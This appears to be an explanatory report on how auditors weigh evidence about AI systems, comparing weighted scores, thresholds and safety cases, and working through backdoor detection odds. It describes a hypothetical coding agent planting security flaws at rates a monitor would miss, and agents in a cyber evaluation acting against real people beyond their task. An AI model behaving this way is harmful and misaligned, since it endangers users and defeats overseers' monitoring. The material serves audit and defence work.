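The assumption that test problems are new to the assistant can fail without any attacker. Suppose the assistant solves 400 of 500 problems in a public coding test, and the auditor finds 200 of the problems, with solutions, in the training data. The assistant solved 190 of those 200 but only 210 of the other 300, so it scored 80 per cent overall but 70 per cent on the unfamiliar problems. The unfamiliar problems may also be harder, so the auditor should check whether other models do worse on them too.

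Monitoring can miss an attack that looks like normal use. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that adds subtle security flaws to American software. It adds them at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code, so a monitor that counts flaws could miss the attack. In their story, the developer takes nine months to discover the backdoor, and companies then have to replace nearly all the code written in the meantime because they can't tell which parts are safe. The story is invented, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is.

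Behaviour tests also need a secure place to run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and changing the design of the tests. For several weeks, poor security therefore kept the institute from gathering some of the evidence that matters most for a highly capable model. The tighter limits on internet access may also make an agent look less dangerous than it is, because the institute had provided that access to match the tools a real attacker would have.

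Containment findings also depend on how capable the model is. A sandbox that held last year's agent may not hold a more capable one. A containment finding should therefore name the model used in the test, and the auditor should reconsider the finding when capability tests show a large improvement.

Evidence about the model is easier to find than evidence about the system around it. Davis and colleagues cite research in which more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent the full system. An auditor who collects existing results may end up with many reports on how a model behaves but no evidence of whether customers are using it.

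### A weighted score

The simplest way to combine findings is to give each kind of evidence a score and a weight, and add them up:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Each *s* is a score out of 100, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose an auditor gives the coding assistant these scores, with equal weights and a pass mark of 70.

| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour tests | 90 |
| Robustness tests | 90 |
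| Fairness tests | 85 |
| Monitoring | 85 |
| Data integrity | 20 |
| Average | 74 |

The assistant passes, and would have passed even with a score of zero for data integrity, because the average would still have been exactly 70. For the score of 20 to make it fail, data integrity would need a weight of about 26 per cent, with the other four scores sharing the rest equally. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the result, and a developer that knows them in advance can work on whichever score is easiest to raise.

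Adding the scores also assumes that a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. This is reasonable if a slightly less accurate assistant is much easier to monitor, but not here, because the 90 for behaviour came from tests that would probably miss a planted backdoor. Scores can still be useful for tracking one system over time or for deciding which of 50 suppliers to audit first.

### Minimum thresholds

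If each kind of evidence must score at least 50, the assistant fails because of its data records, however good its other results are. The developer has to repair those records and can't make up for them with more behaviour tests.

Some developers already use rules like this. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ruled out deploying a model with "High" capability until safeguards had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reached the "Critical" level, it also required such safeguards during development, even if the company had no plans to release the model. OpenAI followed the same logic in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security. Under a weighted score, the training could have continued if the models had done well enough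 on alignment tests.

A minimum needs a clear definition, and "sufficiently minimised" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group advised on safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject its advice, and the board's safety committee oversaw those decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its rules in August 2026. An auditor has to record which version of a threshold applied, since a company could move the threshold when its model approaches it.

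If an audit sets a numerical threshold of 50 for data integrity, a system scoring 49 fails and one scoring 51 passes, although the auditor probably can't measure data integrity to within two points. Developers may also stop improving once they reach the threshold.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that all AI companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to the Greek technology publication InfoCom. For the first limit, they would look mainly at whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. They suggest setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between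 companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't verify, so an auditor could not yet tell whether a company had crossed such a limit.

### A safety case

In a safety case, the developer argues that the system is safe enough for a stated use and attaches evidence to each step. The maker of the coding assistant might claim that a bank's programmers can safely use it for internal software, because:

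- the assistant writes secure code in response to ordinary requests
- nobody has planted a trigger that makes it write insecure code
- the bank's programmers would find insecure code before running it

Suppose data integrity scored 20 because 40 per cent of the training files have no source record and the developer didn't hash any of the files until four months after collecting them. The behaviour tests still support the claim about ordinary requests, but the claim about planted triggers has almost no support. Without a reason to rule out a trigger, the argument depends on the bank's programmers.

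The developer could retrain the assistant without the untraceable files. It could also drop the claim about triggers and provide stronger evidence that programmers catch insecure code. For example, the auditor could add 60 security flaws to the assistant's output and count how many the programmers find. Even if they find 57, the auditor thought of those flaws, and an attacker would try to plant flaws that look like good code. The bank might therefore have to run the software on an isolated network as well. If neither the developer nor the bank will do any of this, the safety case fails despite the four high scores.

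The same data finding could be acceptable for a different use. If a school used the assistant to suggest single lines of code in a beginners' course, a planted security flaw would do little damage, but a weighted score would be 74 for both uses.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour can appear at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This describes the difficulty fairly, but treating a full safety case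 as an aspiration also allows a company to present an incomplete document as progress towards one. An auditor should ask which claims still lack evidence and whether training went ahead anyway.

The developer usually writes the safety case, which is a weakness because a skilled writer can make a thin argument look complete by leaving out a possibility, such as a supplier having forged its delivery logs. The auditor should list ways the system could fail before reading the developer's argument, then check whether it addresses each one. Two auditors may still disagree about whether an argument is convincing, whereas they would get the same average from the same five scores.

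Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A safety case suits this because each claim can have its own expiry condition. The claim about ordinary requests lapses when the developer fine-tunes the assistant again, and the one about programmers lapses when the bank lets the assistant run its own code without review, even if the model hasn't changed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest combining occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with extra reviews after incidents and automatic checks on things that change quickly.

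### How much a second check adds

Suppose again that 1 per cent of models like the coding assistant contain a backdoor, so that 100 in a group of 10,000 have one. A test that catches 30 per cent of backdoors and never gives a false alarm finds 30 of them. Of the 9,970 models that pass, 70 have a backdoor, so a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 per cent to 0.70 per cent.

The auditor now adds a second check that catches 50 per cent of backdoors. The table shows the chance of a backdoor in a model that passes both checks.

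| How the checks overlap | Backdoors missed by both | Models that pass both | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second also catches everything the first did | 50 | 9,950 | 0.50% |
| The checks are independent | 35 | 9,935 | 0.35% |
| The second catches only backdoors the first missed | 20 | 9,920 | 0.20% |

If the second check catches everything the first did, the auditor would get the same 0.50 per cent from the second check alone. But a report that lists two clean results looks more reassuring than a report that lists one.

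To find out which row applies, somebody has to run both checks on the same set of deliberately backdoored models and count the ones that both miss. Without such a test, the auditor can at least choose checks that use different evidence. Two sets of prompts will fail if neither contains the trigger, but comparing a labelling firm's delivery log with the training set doesn't depend on the trigger. A well-placed insider might still defeat both kinds of check by choosing an obscure trigger and editing the log.

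False alarms would have little effect on the chance that a model that passed contains a backdoor. If the first test also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of clean models, that chance would be 0.78 per cent instead of 0.70. But only about 3 per cent of the test's alarms would be correct, because it would flag 990 clean models along with the 30 backdoored ones.

The initial 1 per cent matters more than either test. If the auditor had started from 10 per cent, perhaps because somebody had broken into the training machines, a clean result on the first test would leave a chance of about 7.2 per cent that the model contains a backdoor. The starting figure is a judgement, because nobody has reliable figures on how many models contain backdoors. Security findings are among the best grounds for that judgement, so they also affect how much the auditor should worry before testing the model.

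### How real schemes set their weights

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to remove the assessor's opinion from the scoring. They criticise earlier methods that depend on expert-assigned weights, because different assessors can reach different results from the same evidence. For each safeguard, an assessor inspects a particular file or log and uses a fixed rubric to score the safeguard from 0 to 3. A program then calculates how feasible each known attack is, also from 0 to 3. The attacks and the defences against them come from ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE.

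Huang and colleagues applied this to five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the results as if a chosen group of safeguards had the top score. The total risk index fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, which is software for running models, and from 324 to 266 for a project called Cassava Example. In KServe, the number of attacks with the lowest feasibility rose from two to nine. However, the worst attack stayed as feasible as before because the safeguards against it were not in the improved group, and a buyer who looked only at the total would miss this.

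Huang and colleagues also proved that, under their rules, a stronger safeguard never makes an attack more feasible. The proof shows that the rules are consistent, but not that a safeguard with a score of 3 stops real attackers, and they state that they don't estimate how often attacks happen. People still had to decide which safeguards count against which attack and how much damage each attack would do. The method records these judgements in a written policy, where an auditor can read and challenge them.

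Other schemes rely more openly on judgement. The AI assessment catalogue that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS published in 2021 covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. Assessors decide how much protection the system's use requires in each area and consider conflicts between areas at the end, instead of adding up points. Training data has no area of its own, so assessors must look for data problems under several headings. The voluntary quality standard from MISSION KI, a German government-backed project, also begins with an analysis of how much protection a use requires.

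The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index averages the grades that experts give companies in several areas. A high grade in one area can therefore offset a low grade in another, although readers can look up the grade for each area. The grades cover companies' published policies and practices, so even a top grade would not show that a particular model's training data was intact.

Surveys of experts don't provide usable weights either. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading developers should do. On average, they agreed with all 50. Ninety-eight per cent supported evaluations of dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, and red-teaming. Another statement concerned military-grade information security. But respondents didn't have to choose between the measures,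 so an auditor can't use the survey to decide whether to spend the last week of an audit on security or on behaviour tests. The survey also took place before the agent incidents of 2026, which may have changed some experts' views.

Evidence can support some parts of the weighting an auditor gives to security and data findings. Researchers have measured detection rates for certain backdoors, and a developer can measure how quickly its staff respond to an alarm. The chance of an attack, the harm it would do and the acceptable level of risk are still mostly judgements. An auditor who reports a single score, such as 74 out of 100, should say which parts rest on measurement and which on judgement, and recalculate the score with other plausible weights.

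### Which evidence should come first

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, states in its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices that the safety of advanced AI systems "cannot be assured without robust security practices". The argument is strong for any claim about a deployed model, since an intruder who can change the weights can invalidate everything the testers found. But security does not fix problems that come from training. If the coding assistant gives dangerous medical advice because its training data was full of it, it will still do so on a perfectly secure server.

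Those who put behaviour tests first can reply that harm to customers comes from what a system does, whatever the state of its records. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports on a network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union trying to agree on how to test advanced AI. It argues that trust depends on a shared understanding of why AI systems behave as they do. In the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says the institute's report on its model tests puts "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the debate.

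Tests are the most direct evidence of ordinary behaviour. An auditor who wants to know whether the assistant writes insecure code should ask it to write code before reviewing access lists. Tests can also expose harm from causes that no security check covers, such as honest mistakes in the data. Data and security findings are most useful for backdoors, where tests are weakest.

Banerjee and Aarne prefer a layered defence that combines security for the training infrastructure, data audits, model evaluation, and "AI control", which means watching a deployed model and blocking harmful actions. AI control doesn't depend on being certain that a model is free of tampering, which may never be possible. They consider all four layers underdeveloped and don't expect market incentives alone to fix that. Several weak layers can still stop an attack that would get through any one of them, if they don't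 all fail for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* also lists several kinds of protection, including limits on a model's capabilities, training for better behaviour, detection and intervention, and access restrictions.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "first" can refer to the order of the work or to the share of the budget. The auditor should establish early on that the tested files are the deployed files, since every later result depends on it and the check takes little work. But security may not deserve most of the budget. Once the auditor has identified the model and found no serious weakness in its protection, another week of behaviour tests may be worth more than another week of reading access logs. The positions do disagree about what to do when security is poor and can't be fixed quickly. On the security-first view,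 the developer should stop. A supporter of layered defence might let it continue with tighter monitoring, as long as an intruder who got past the security couldn't also switch off the monitor.

### How the balance shifts from training to release

In its November 2026 account, OpenAI describes combining four main kinds of protection differently at different stages: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. During research, it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. This makes sense because a model still in training may behave in ways that later training would remove, so OpenAI shouldn't rely on it to behave well.

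When employees start to use a model, they may give it access to the wider internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal systems. A strict sandbox would make it useless for this work. IT之家 reports that at this stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, safeguards around the whole system and live monitoring, especially for attempts to get around restrictions or leak confidential information. After public release, the company must also handle misuse and misbehaviour across a very large number of users.

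Data findings should therefore gain weight as a model moves towards release. A backdoor that makes the model send code to an attacker does little harm in an isolated sandbox. It becomes dangerous when an engineer gives the model access to the company's code and the internet, because the company then relies more on the model's training to prevent such behaviour. If an auditor accepted weak data records because the sandbox was strong, that acceptance should expire when the model leaves the sandbox.

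OpenAI says the break-in at Hugging Face showed that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone. It is introducing a safety case process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and accepts that this will slow releases. Monitoring may not make up for weaknesses elsewhere either, because OpenAI found that it gets harder as models become more capable. None of the outside assessments that ITPro describes aims to trace where the training data came from, so even favourable reports from all four assessors would leave a gap in a safety case.

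The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, gives another reason to look at earlier stages. The institute argues that rapid progress has outpaced several risk-management practices, especially because risks now appear during development. It considers new technical practices and controls urgent, and wants to work on them with developers to inform later formal standards, not to impose requirements. This supports moving some audit effort from the finished model to the training environment.

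### A hospital's model and a frontier developer's agent

A hospital might download an open model, fine-tune it on 8,000 of its own discharge letters and use it to draft new ones, with a doctor reading every draft. A frontier developer might train an agent that can write software, log in to other services and work for days without supervision. The table shows one reasonable way to divide an auditor's attention.

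| Evidence | Hospital's model | Frontier developer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the weights | Moderate: the original is public, but the fine-tuned version may reveal patients' details | Very high: a thief could run the agent without its safeguards |
| Integrity of the weights | High, but cheap to check with hashes | Very high, and harder because the weights change throughout training |
| Training data | High: staff can examine much of the fine-tuning data | High: people can read only a tiny part of it |
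| Behaviour tests | Very high, using letters from the hospital's own departments | Very high, with allowance for behaviour that changes during a test |
| Fairness tests | High: errors may be more common for some groups of patients | Depends on whether its work affects decisions about people |
| Monitoring | Moderate, while doctors really do read the drafts | Very high: it can act faster than people can review its actions |

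The hospital can't inspect the data used to train the original model, and its auditor should report that as a gap. The hospital can compare the downloaded files with the published hashes, keep the model disconnected from the internet and check its own letters thoroughly. Specialists could review a sample of 400 letters in a few weeks. If the model leaves allergies out of 3 per cent of its drafts, that is a more urgent problem than any weakness in the hospital's defences against a foreign intelligence service.

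Banerjee and Aarne limit their strictest demands to frontier systems, to spare smaller projects unnecessary costs. The hospital still has to protect patients, and if its software counts as a medical device, the law may set minimum requirements that apply however the auditor weighs the evidence. Health care is the most common field in the audit literature that Davis and colleagues reviewed, at 34.5 per cent of the documents. Generative, general-purpose and multimodal systems together account for 29.3 per cent, so an auditor of the frontier agent has less earlier work to draw on.

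Running its own copy also changes the hospital's availability risks. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Nobody can cut off the hospital's downloaded model in this way, but hospital staff have to keep it running and repair it at night.

A rough calculation can help decide whether a check is worth its cost. If 1 per cent of models have a backdoor, the test with a 30 per cent detection rate has a 0.3 per cent chance of catching one. If a backdoor would cost the hospital £10 million, the test saves it £30,000 on average. If a backdoor in the frontier agent would cost £1 billion, the same test saves £3 million. A £100,000 test would therefore be clearly worth buying for the developer but not for the hospital. The hospital's model may also be less likely to have a backdoor,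 since fewer people have a reason to attack it, although someone who poisoned the original model would affect everyone who downloaded it, including the hospital.

These weights hold only while the hospital uses the model in the same way. Doctors who have read a thousand good drafts may start to sign them without reading them, which removes the main reason for giving monitoring a moderate weight. The auditor can test for this by adding an obvious error to a few drafts, with the hospital's permission and a second doctor ready to catch any that get through. If the hospital later lets the model order medicines directly, the model is acting as an agent, and the auditor has to examine which accounts it can use, who can stop it, and how long an order takes to reach a patient.
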